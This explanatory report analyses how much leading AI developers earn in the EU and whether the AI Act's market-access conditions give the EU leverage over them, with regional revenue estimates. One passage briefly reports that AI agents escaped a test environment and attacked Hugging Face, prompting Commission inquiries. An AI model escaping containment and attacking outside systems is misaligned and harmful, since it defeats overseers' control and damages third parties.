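# How much leading AI developers depend on the EU market, and whether that still gives the EU influence over them

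## How access to the EU market gives the EU influence over AI developers

The European Union (EU) is a single market of 27 member states with about 450 million inhabitants. It has little direct authority over foreign companies, but it sets the terms on which they may sell to customers there. Market-access leverage is the influence a government gains over a foreign company by making sales in its territory conditional on following its rules.

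Since August 2025, the EU has set conditions for offering artificial intelligence (AI) in its market. They place the greatest burden on developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (owned by Alphabet) and Meta. All four are based in the United States. The EU's influence over them depends on how much they earn in Europe and how much its rules cost them.

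### What the AI Act requires

The conditions come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses training compute as a rough test. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

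Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, providers must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

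A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it offers the model.

Providers have further duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be during training. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) then requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risks it finds. The provider must also protect the model and its hardware against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Models released under an open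 licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

All of this depends on whether the provider places the model on the EU market. It doesn't matter whether customers reach the model through a download, a cloud service or an app, or where the provider trained it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the copyright duty applies to training anywhere in the world if the model is then sold in the EU. Models still in research are outside the Act, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Purely internal use can also fall outside it, but the exception in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not cover models with systemic risk.

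In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in such cases. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* acknowledged that the rules do not cover testing, but said they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer that stopped selling in Europe could still fall under the Act after such an accident. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

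### What the Commission can do

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), it can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during it, the Commission can make them binding.

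The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, although withdrawal from the market is the most direct form of market-access leverage. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to the 24th, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to the 29th. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published an adequate summary of their training data and had not taken part in the dialogues.

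On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about escaped agents, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a step the Commission could still take, although some news reports in October had already called the inquiry an investigation.

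### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of how such powers work at a distance comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its rules to the rest of the world without treaties and without other countries' cooperation, because companies adopt them for commercial reasons. The theory has five conditions:

1. The market is large enough that foreign companies do not want to give it up.
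2. The regulator has the capacity to write workable rules and to punish breaches.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere. A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell under the laxer ones too.
4. The targets of the rules cannot easily move. Capital can go to another financial centre, but consumers stay where they live.
5. The product is costly to split by region, so that one version for the whole world is cheaper than two.

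The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, is the usual example. In one count, 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, although the GDPR does not require this for Americans.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's theory to the AI Act while the Act was still a draft. It divides a company's decision in two. The company first decides whether the EU market is worth staying in. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a different version for other countries. A Brussels effect requires the company to stay and to sell the compliant product everywhere. Market-access leverage requires only that it stay, because a developer that sells one model in Germany and a laxer one in Texas has still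 followed EU rules in Germany.

The paper estimates the EU's share of the global AI market in three ways. Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2021, or 20%. The European Commission's method, which uses the EU's share of the software market as a proxy, gives 22%. Using the EU's share of world output gives 15%, and the paper concludes that the share is "no lower than 15%". These figures cover spending on all kinds of AI before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how much of OpenAI's or Google's revenue comes from Europe.

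Their most useful addition concerns the fifth condition. Splitting a product costs more the earlier in production the two versions must diverge, which they call early forking. Tesla met a European rule on driver assistance by switching off functions in a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI developer could just as easily limit to Europe a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine. But to limit compliance with a rule about training data to Europe, the developer might have to train a second model. For general-purpose models, they therefore expected a Brussels effect in some cases, depending partly on whether the final Act would cover such models and whether compliance would require changes to training.

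Legislators have since settled the first point, as the Act covers these models directly. The second is less clear. Most of the duties are documentation, testing and security work that a developer does once per model, so it has little reason to build a separate European version. Copyright is the most likely exception, because the required policy on works whose owners have reserved their rights affects the training data.

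Siegmann and Anderljung also saw limits to the EU's influence. Companies might launch in other markets first and bring products to Europe later, and the regulators' expertise in AI was hard to judge. They also discussed the view of policy analyst Alex Engler, who expected only a limited Brussels effect, strongest for online platforms such as LinkedIn that use the same algorithms across countries.

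### Units of measurement

The EU share is the part of a developer's worldwide revenue that comes from customers in the 27 member states. Companies rarely publish it. Some report revenue for "Europe", which usually includes the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway, none of them EU members. Others report it for EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). An EMEA figure is an upper limit on the EU share, which has to be estimated from it. The $17 billion above also covers the European continent rather than the EU alone, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out in a footnote.

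A company's EU share of revenue is meaningful only if the EU figure and the total are the same kind of revenue and cover the same period. Recognised revenue is what a company has booked as sales in a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, often one month's sales times twelve, and a company may not earn that amount in any actual year. The two differ widely for a fast-growing company. If a company's monthly sales rose evenly from $100 million in January to $1.2 billion in December, its recognised revenue for the year would be $7.8 billion, but its December run-rate would be $14.4 billion. If a fifth of each month's sales came from the EU, its recognised EU revenue would be $1.56 billion. Dividing that by the run-rate would give an EU share of 11% instead of 20%.

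### Comply, leave, or break the rules

A developer facing EU rules has three choices. If it complies, it keeps its European sales but pays for compliance, and it may have to launch later or with fewer features.

A developer that leaves the EU market saves the costs of complying with EU rules but gives up its sales there. It loses less than its full EU revenue, because it no longer needs the computing power and staff used to serve European customers. The loss is the contribution margin, the part of each unit of revenue left after subtracting the costs that would disappear with the sale. The break-even share is the EU share of revenue at which complying and leaving are equally profitable. A developer can also leave partially, by withholding or delaying a single model in Europe while continuing the rest of its business there.

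The third choice is to stay and break the rules. The developer keeps its sales and saves the cost of compliance for as long as the Commission does not act. It risks a fine, or an order that shuts it out of the market on the Commission's timetable instead of its own. Weaker enforcement makes this choice more attractive, and Siegmann and Anderljung warned that without enforcement companies could ignore EU rules even inside the EU. The AI Office may have too few staff to enforce the rules well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030.

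### The claim that money elsewhere weakens the EU

Some critics argue that market access no longer gives the EU much influence over AI. The Recursive's *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* accepts that using market access as leverage worked for privacy and competition law, but argues that AI depends on chips and computing capacity that Europe does not control. The Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) likewise argues that geopolitics has turned Europe's dependence on foreign technology into a vulnerability. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares American technology companies to landlords and Europeans to tenants who can hardly enforce rules against them. It says the three largest American cloud companies hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market.

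These arguments are about how much Europe needs the developers. The financial version of the claim is that the developers need European customers less as they find money in government contracts, computing deals and investor capital, and that European rules therefore matter less to them.

In a Global Finance interview, *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford said that few companies can afford to abandon trade with Europe, though she granted that economic power is gradually shifting to Asia and other growing markets. Other writers focus on weaknesses in Brussels. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* cites the EU's new priority of competitiveness and questions how vigorously the EU will enforce its digital laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that Europe could lose both its technological autonomy and its regulatory influence. If these writers are right, European influence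 could fade even while developers' European revenue grows.

The financial version also has a gap in its logic, because income from other sources weakens the EU's influence only if something connects that income to the decision whether to stay in Europe. A company that makes $1 billion of profit in Europe loses $1 billion by leaving, whether it makes $2 billion or $20 billion elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung also argue that the absolute size of the EU market determines whether companies stay, while its relative size matters for whether they apply EU rules worldwide.

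A developer's interests outside Europe may weaken the EU's influence in several ways. Complying may mean changing or delaying a model that the developer sells everywhere, so the cost grows with its business outside Europe. Computing capacity may be so scarce that other customers would buy whatever European customers gave up. A large customer such as the US government may object to the compliance itself, or investors may care more about speed than about European profit. But sales outside Europe can also strengthen the EU's influence, because the maximum fine for a developer that stays in the EU and breaks its rules rises with worldwide turnover.

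## European revenue at Alphabet and Meta, and how much of it is AI revenue

As listed companies, Alphabet and Meta publish their revenue by region, but neither gives a figure for the EU or discloses AI revenue by region. Estimating what EU customers pay them for AI therefore takes two steps, first estimating the EU's share of the reported region's revenue and then AI's share of that. The second step is much less certain.

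### Revenue by region

In 2025, $117.2 billion (29%) of Alphabet's $402.8 billion revenue came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA), and $46.6 billion (23%) of Meta's $201.0 billion came from Europe. The table below shows recognised revenue in billions of dollars, taken from the revenue notes in the two companies' annual accounts, as republished on the website edgar.tools (2026).

| Region | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
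|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, United States | 146.3 | 170.4 | 194.2 | 17% | 14% |
| Alphabet, EMEA | 91.0 | 102.1 | 117.2 | 12% | 15% |
| Alphabet, Asia-Pacific | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.7 | 10% | 19% |
| Meta, United States and Canada | 52.9 | 63.2 | 78.9 | 20% | 25% |
| Meta, Europe | 31.2 | 38.4 | 46.6 | 23% | 21% |
| Meta, Asia-Pacific | 36.2 | 45.0 | 53.8 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta, rest of world | 14.7 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 22% | 21% |

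The rest of Alphabet's revenue comes almost entirely from Canada and Latin America.

Europe's share of Meta's revenue was 23% in all three years. Meta's European revenue grew by an average of 12.5% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Europe — Revenue*, a page on the financial data site opencapital.sh. That implies about $29 billion in 2021, so European revenue rose by only about 7% between 2021 and 2023, then by 49% over the next two years. The same page gives $13.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026, 38% more than a year earlier. Exchange rates may account for part of that increase, since Meta reports in dollars and many European customers pay in euros or pounds.

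Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter reports EMEA revenue of $32.5 billion, 15% more than a year earlier. But the region's share of total revenue fell from 29% to 27% because US revenue grew by 32%.

The likely cause is Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and sells software to businesses. Its revenue rose by 82% over the same year, from $13.6 billion to $24.8 billion, while the rest of Alphabet grew by about 14%. EMEA revenue grew by 15%, close to the rate for Alphabet without Cloud. So either most of Cloud's growth came from outside the region, or Google's advertising grew much more slowly there than elsewhere. The first explanation fits the jump in US revenue better.

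Alphabet and Meta assign revenue to a region by the customer's address, and in advertising the customer is the advertiser, not the person who sees the advert. If a Chinese retailer pays Instagram to reach shoppers in France, the money counts as Asia-Pacific revenue, while a German carmaker's spending on adverts to Americans counts as European revenue. The regional figures therefore don't match what either company would lose by leaving the EU. Meta would lose the retailer's French campaign but might keep the carmaker's American one.

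### From the reported region to the EU

Alphabet's 29% and Meta's 23% are not directly comparable, partly because the two regions cover different countries. Meta's "Europe" includes non-EU countries such as Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. It excludes the Middle East and Africa, which Meta counts under the rest of the world. Alphabet's region includes both.

A simple way to estimate the EU's share of European revenue is to assume that revenue is proportional to gross domestic product (GDP). In 2024, GDP was about $19.4 trillion in the EU, $3.6 trillion in the UK, $1.3 trillion in Turkey, $0.9 trillion in Switzerland, $0.5 trillion in Norway and $0.5 trillion in the smaller non-EU countries combined. This estimate excludes Russia because it blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022 and because Alphabet and Meta stopped selling advertising there. The total is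 $26.2 trillion, and the EU accounts for 74% of it.

That estimate is probably too high, because British advertisers spend more online, relative to the size of the economy, than advertisers in most EU countries. If the UK economy is counted double, the EU's share of Meta's European revenue falls to 65% (19.4 ÷ 29.8). If it is counted triple, the share falls to 58% (19.4 ÷ 33.4).

Alphabet's EMEA revenue also includes the Middle East and Africa, whose combined GDP is about $6 trillion. Online advertising markets there are less developed, so the estimate counts only half of that GDP, adding $3 trillion to each total. The EU's share of EMEA revenue is then 66%, 59% or 53%, depending on the weight given to the UK. Counting the two regions' full GDP would lower each figure by another four to six percentage points.

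| Estimates for 2025 | UK counted three times | UK counted twice | UK counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU part of Meta's European revenue | 58% | 65% | 74% |
| Meta's EU revenue | $27 billion | $30 billion | $34 billion |
| Meta's EU share | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| EU part of Alphabet's EMEA revenue | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| Alphabet's EU revenue | $62 billion | $69 billion | $77 billion |
| Alphabet's EU share | 15% | 17% | 19% |

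The weights are assumptions, and GDP is a better guide to advertising revenue than to cloud revenue, where a few very large contracts can bring in more than a whole country. Still, the EU share is unlikely to be far outside these ranges. For the EU to account for 20% of Meta's revenue, for example, it would have to supply 86% of Meta's European revenue, which would leave very little for the UK, Switzerland, Norway and Turkey combined. The ranges are also close to the 15% to 22% that Siegmann and Anderljung estimated for the EU's share of worldwide AI spending, although that is a different market.

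With the same weights, the EU accounted for 14% to 18% of Alphabet's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or $17 billion to $21 billion. That share was one or two points lower than a year earlier, but EU revenue was about 15% higher. If the amount of revenue, rather than the share, determines whether a company stays in a market, Alphabet had more reason to stay in the EU in 2026 than in 2025.

### Three definitions of AI revenue

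Most of this money comes from advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, adverts brought in $81.6 billion of Alphabet's $119.8 billion in revenue. At Meta they brought in $59.4 billion of $60.8 billion, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Either company's share of AI revenue therefore depends almost entirely on whether advertising counts as AI revenue.

**Subscriptions and model access.** The narrow definition covers only what customers pay to use a model. Consumers pay for the most capable versions of Google's Gemini models through Google One, a subscription that also includes other services. Alphabet reports that income on the same line as YouTube subscriptions, app store fees and Pixel phones, and the line totaled $12.9 billion. Businesses pay for the models through Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise, and Alphabet counts those payments under Google Cloud.

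Alphabet does not report revenue from AI plans or model access separately, so any estimate rests on assumptions. If AI plans make up 5% to 15% of the subscriptions line, they bring in $0.6 billion to $1.9 billion. If model access makes up 5% to 20% of Cloud revenue, it brings in $1.2 billion to $5.0 billion. Together they total $1.9 billion to $6.9 billion, or 2% to 6% of Alphabet's revenue for the quarter.

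Meta's figures give a firmer upper limit on its AI revenue. Its apps earned $1.0 billion from sources other than advertising, mostly from businesses that pay to send messages on WhatsApp and from subscriptions. That $1.0 billion would include any income from Meta One, a new subscription with AI features, and from developers who pay to use the Muse Spark model. AI revenue on the narrow definition was therefore less than 2% of Meta's total, and probably far less, since Meta had only just launched both products. Smart glasses that run Muse Spark would add little, because the whole division that makes them, which also sells virtual reality headsets, had revenue of $431 million.

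**AI cloud services.** The middle definition adds the computing power and software that cloud companies sell to businesses for AI. Under this definition, Alphabet's AI revenue is at most $26.7 billion, which counts all of Google Cloud plus the AI subscriptions. The actual figure is lower because Google Cloud also sells office software, cybersecurity and data storage.

Cloud's growth gives a lower figure. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed that growth to strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI solutions. If the whole increase of $11.1 billion over the year was AI revenue, and none of the earlier revenue was, the total with AI subscriptions is $11.8 billion. Some of the growth came from other products, but some of the earlier revenue was already for AI, so the two errors partly cancel out. The middle definition therefore puts AI at 10% to 22% of Alphabet's revenue.

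On the same assumptions, the upper limit of that range rose from 22% of Alphabet's revenue to 26% in three months. Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026) reports that Cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, while advertising grew by 11%. Subscriptions, platforms and devices brought in $14.3 billion, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) mentions strong demand for the AI plans in Google One.

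The middle definition adds almost nothing to Meta's AI revenue. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July that the company was receiving many offers for its computing capacity, but he described selling it directly as only a possibility.

The broad definition of AI revenue includes revenue from adverts that AI helps to choose, create or place. Including Google's advertising brings Alphabet's AI revenue to between $93 billion and $108 billion, or 78% to 90% of its revenue.

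How much of Meta's revenue counts as AI revenue depends on how much AI an advert must involve. Meta's Advantage+ tools, which use AI to run campaigns for advertisers, had a run-rate of more than $75 billion a year. That is about $19 billion over three months, or 31% of Meta's revenue in the same period. But Meta also uses language models to predict which adverts will interest which users, whether or not the advertiser has chosen Advantage+. If that use of AI is enough for an advert to count, nearly all of Meta's revenue is AI revenue.

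The next table compares the three definitions for the second quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. The EU columns show 14% to 18% of Alphabet's AI revenue and 13% to 17% of Meta's, on the assumption that the EU's share of AI revenue is the same as its share of total revenue. All the figures are estimates.

| Definition | Alphabet, worldwide | Alphabet, EU | Meta, worldwide | Meta, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
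| Narrow: subscriptions and model access | 1.9–6.9 | 0.3–1.2 | under 1.0 | under 0.2 |
| Middle: plus AI cloud services | 12–27 | 1.7–4.8 | under 1.0 | under 0.2 |
| Broad: plus advertising that AI improves | 93–108 | 13–19 | 19–60 | 2–10 |

Alphabet's EU figures for the first two definitions are probably too high, since Cloud seems to have grown mostly outside Europe. Meta's narrow figure is uncertain because much of it comes from WhatsApp's paid messaging, which may not be spread across regions in the same way as advertising.

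Each of the three definitions only approximates the revenue that the AI Act puts at stake. The broad one counts the full price of adverts that companies might have bought anyway. Companies advertised on Google and Facebook long before either had a large language model, and most would continue if the newest model were unavailable in Europe. The middle definition includes revenue from customers who rent Google's chips to run their own models, and who may keep paying Google even if it never releases another Gemini model in the EU. The narrow definition is closest to what a developer gives up by withholding a model, but it misses sales that depend on the model indirectly, such as a cloud contract that a customer signs because it includes Gemini.

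### Keeping the advertising and withholding the model

The two companies therefore earn a great deal of revenue in the EU, but little of it comes from AI. This affects each of a developer's three choices differently.

Revenue from search adverts and Instagram raises the maximum fine Alphabet and Meta face for breaking EU rules, even if the breach concerns a model that earns almost nothing. For Meta, such a fine could exceed several years of AI sales in the EU. Both companies also have offices, customers and bank accounts in the EU, which makes fines easier to collect than from a company with no European business.

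Alphabet has shown that it will pay large European fines and stay. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), a summary of Alphabet's third-quarter report, lists a $5.2 billion payment for the EU's fine over Android, Google's phone operating system. It also lists a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large online platforms. Google appealed those two fines in October. The Android payment equals roughly 7% to 8% of Alphabet's estimated EU revenue for 2025. A company that expects to earn that revenue every year has little reason to leave over a fine of this size.

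However, withholding a model costs little revenue, and it removes the risk of a fine for placing that model on the EU market without complying with the AI Act. The Commission's power under the Act to restrict or recall a product applies to the model, not to the rest of the company. If Meta keeps Muse Spark out of the EU, European companies can still advertise on Facebook. On the narrow definition of AI revenue, Meta would give up less than 2% of its EU revenue, assuming AI makes up the same share of its revenue there as elsewhere. Meta has withheld models from the EU before, and it refused to sign the Code of Practice.

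The EU therefore has less influence over Meta's models than the size of Meta's advertising business there suggests. Meta must either comply with a privacy law that covers Facebook or risk losing $27 billion to $34 billion a year. Under the AI Act, it has a third option, which would cost less than $0.7 billion a year on these estimates.

Google has more to lose because companies often buy models together with storage, security and data services. A European customer that cannot get the newest Gemini model from Google Cloud may move the whole contract to a competitor. Google's loss could then approach the middle estimate of $1.7 billion to $4.8 billion a quarter. Google has also built AI into its search engine, through written summaries called AI Overviews and a conversational version called AI Mode. It could continue to run these in Europe on an older model that complies with the Act. The only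 loss there would be in quality, and its effect on revenue would depend on how far ahead competitors were.

Meta's advertising revenue may also become harder to separate from AI revenue. On the July call, Meta said it had begun using its Muse models to classify and summarise videos for its recommendation systems. It also said that improvements to its advertising models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, the purchases or other actions that advertisers pay to bring about, by 15.7%. Meta did not say how much revenue this added. But if doing without its newest models in the EU cost Meta even 5% of its revenue there, it would lose $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion a year, at least twice the upper limit for its AI sales in the EU.

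It is less clear whether the AI Act would force Meta to make that sacrifice. A system trained only to rank adverts can hardly do many different tasks, so it probably isn't a general-purpose AI model. Muse Spark is one, and if Meta used it to choose what Europeans see on Instagram, it would be harder to argue that the model was not on the EU market. Meta could still avoid this by running separate, smaller models for recommendations in Europe. Those models would perform somewhat worse, but Meta would lose much less than it would by leaving.

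## European revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have no large advertising business. Almost all their revenue comes from selling access to their models, so either company would lose nearly everything it earns in the EU if it withheld all its models there. Their AI revenue is therefore easy to identify, but it is harder to determine where it comes from. The main evidence for Anthropic is the US share of its 2025 sales. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish regional figures. The best estimates of the EU share of revenue are about 15% for Anthropic (range 9% to 22%) and 16% for OpenAI (range 11% to 22%).

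### Anthropic's total revenue

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November for a Nasdaq listing, which required it to publish its accounts (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives its recognised revenue, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

| Period | Recognised revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion |
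| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *„Антропик“ набра рекордните 81,3 млрд. долара при първичното си публично предлагане*, which relays Reuters. This is much higher than its recognised revenue for the twelve months to September, which was $35.3 billion. That total combines $33.2 billion from the first nine months of 2026 with $2.0 billion from the last quarter of 2025. The last-quarter figure is the total for 2025 minus the figure for the first nine months of that year in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).

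Revenue is growing so fast that regional figures can quickly become outdated. Anthropic earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, so a regional split for 2025 describes a much smaller company.

### From non-US revenue to the EU

The US accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a copy of the draft filing. If the US share was 65%, sales outside the US were about $1.6 billion.

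That 35% is an upper limit on direct sales to EU customers, because it also includes sales in countries outside the EU. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* quotes the prospectus as listing operations in "the UK, the EU, Canada, and Asia-Pacific".

GDP offers a rough way to divide up the 35%, as it did for Meta and Alphabet. Against the EU's $19.4 trillion, the other rich countries where Anthropic sells Claude, its family of models, had a combined GDP of about $17.0 trillion in 2024:

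- $3.6 trillion in the UK;
- $9.3 trillion in Japan, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan, Singapore and New Zealand;
- $4.1 trillion in Canada, Switzerland, Norway and Israel.

The rest of the world adds about $24 trillion, leaving out China and Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

Britain probably spends a lot on AI relative to its GDP, as it does on advertising. Some Asia-Pacific markets may be similar. In September 2025 Anthropic said that people in South Korea, Australia and Singapore used Claude more per head than Americans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Poorer countries probably spend less. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter.

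| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of UK GDP | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of GDP in the six Asia-Pacific countries | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of GDP in the rest of the world | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| EU part of non-US revenue | 30% | 42% | 53% |

In the central case, the weighted total is $46.0 trillion, and the EU's $19.4 trillion is 42% of it. Taking 42% of the 35% of revenue that comes from outside the US gives an EU share of 15% of total revenue, or about $0.7 billion in 2025. The low and high weights give shares of 10% and 19%.

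A comparison with Alphabet provides a check on Anthropic's EU share. Alphabet's estimated EU revenue in 2025 was $62 billion to $77 billion, or 30% to 37% of its revenue outside the US. If the EU made up the same proportion of Anthropic's non-US revenue, it would account for 10% to 13% of Anthropic's total revenue. The true figure is probably higher, because Alphabet earns a lot from advertisers in Asia who want to reach customers abroad, and Anthropic has no equivalent business.

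### The claim of ninefold growth

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that EMEA had become its fastest-growing region. Run-rate revenue there had grown more than ninefold in a year, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. The whole company was growing almost as fast, so this is weak evidence that Europe was quickly becoming more important to Anthropic.

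Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*, which also relays Reuters, put Anthropic's worldwide run-rate at nearly $1 billion in December 2024. It had passed $5 billion by August 2025, and Sacra puts it at $9 billion at the end of that year. If it grew steadily from August to December, it was about $7 billion in early November, compared with probably between $0.8 billion and $1.0 billion a year earlier. On these estimates, the company as a whole grew between sevenfold and ninefold over that year.

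If EMEA revenue grew ninefold, the region's share of Anthropic's revenue rose by a factor of 1.0 (9 ÷ 9) to 1.3 (9 ÷ 7). A region that had supplied 18% of Anthropic's revenue would have supplied 18% to 23% a year later. The factor could be slightly higher, since Anthropic said "more than" nine times.

EMEA's ninefold run-rate growth is not directly comparable with the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's recognised revenue between 2024 and 2025. The run-rate figure compares two moments a year apart, while the recognised revenue figure compares two whole calendar years, and 2024 includes many months when Anthropic sold very little. Comparing the two growth rates would therefore make EMEA look as though it was falling behind when it was not.

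The claim also does not show how large EMEA's share was to begin with. Some of the growth happened outside the EU, where Anthropic had two of its three European offices at the time, in London and Zurich. The claim is best read as weak evidence that the EU share was stable or rising in 2025.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Many companies buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from Anthropic. A company that already rents computing power from Amazon can add Claude to its existing contract and bill. Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through these cloud providers made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express.

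Sales through cloud marketplaces make the regional figures harder to interpret. If a French insurer buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic could assign the revenue to France or to the country of the Amazon company that pays Anthropic. If Anthropic uses the payer's country and the payer is American, the sale would look American. Amazon sells cloud services to customers across Europe and the Middle East through a company in Luxembourg, so a sale to a bank in Dubai could look like EU revenue.

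In the extreme case, if Anthropic counted all marketplace sales in 2025 as American, its non-US revenue (35% of the total) would have come entirely from direct sales (53% of the total). About two-thirds of direct sales would then have been foreign (35 ÷ 53). If marketplace customers were spread across countries in the same way as direct customers, the true EU share of revenue would be about 28% instead of 15%.

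Anthropic's accounting makes this unlikely. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $16 expense (gross booking) or just $84 of revenue (net booking). Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in such fees on $2.16 billion of marketplace sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar, and found that it lists them as expenses. That points to gross booking, which companies normally use when they regard the end user as their customer. A company that sees the end user as its customer also has good reason to assign revenue by the end user's address.

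Gross booking, which counts marketplace fees as revenue, has little effect on the EU share. Net booking would have reduced Anthropic's total 2025 revenue from $4.59 billion to $4.23 billion. An EU share of 15% would then become 14% if every EU customer bought through a marketplace, or 16% if none did. The booking method matters more when comparing companies, because a developer that books net will report less revenue than Anthropic on identical sales. Gross revenue also overstates what a developer would lose by leaving the EU, since it would no longer pay marketplace fees on those sales.

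### Customers who serve Europeans from elsewhere

Large customers are another reason that where Anthropic records revenue differs from where people use its models. Its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The top five's share was 21% in the third quarter, based on Sacra's figures, so Anthropic seems to be becoming less dependent on a few buyers.

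Some large customers build Claude into software they sell to others. If an American company buys $100 million of access to Claude and earns a sixth of its revenue in the EU, roughly $17 million of Anthropic's sales depend on European users, although they are recorded as American revenue. If Anthropic's five largest customers were all American companies of this kind, about 4% of its revenue would depend indirectly on the EU (a sixth of their 25% share).

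Multinational companies have a similar effect, because a contract signed in New York could cover staff in Berlin and Madrid. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, many of them in Europe.

EU revenue can also include spending on use outside the EU. The German software company SAP and the Swedish start-up Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps, are Anthropic customers that sell worldwide. Their payments for Claude count as EU revenue even when the person using it is in Chicago.

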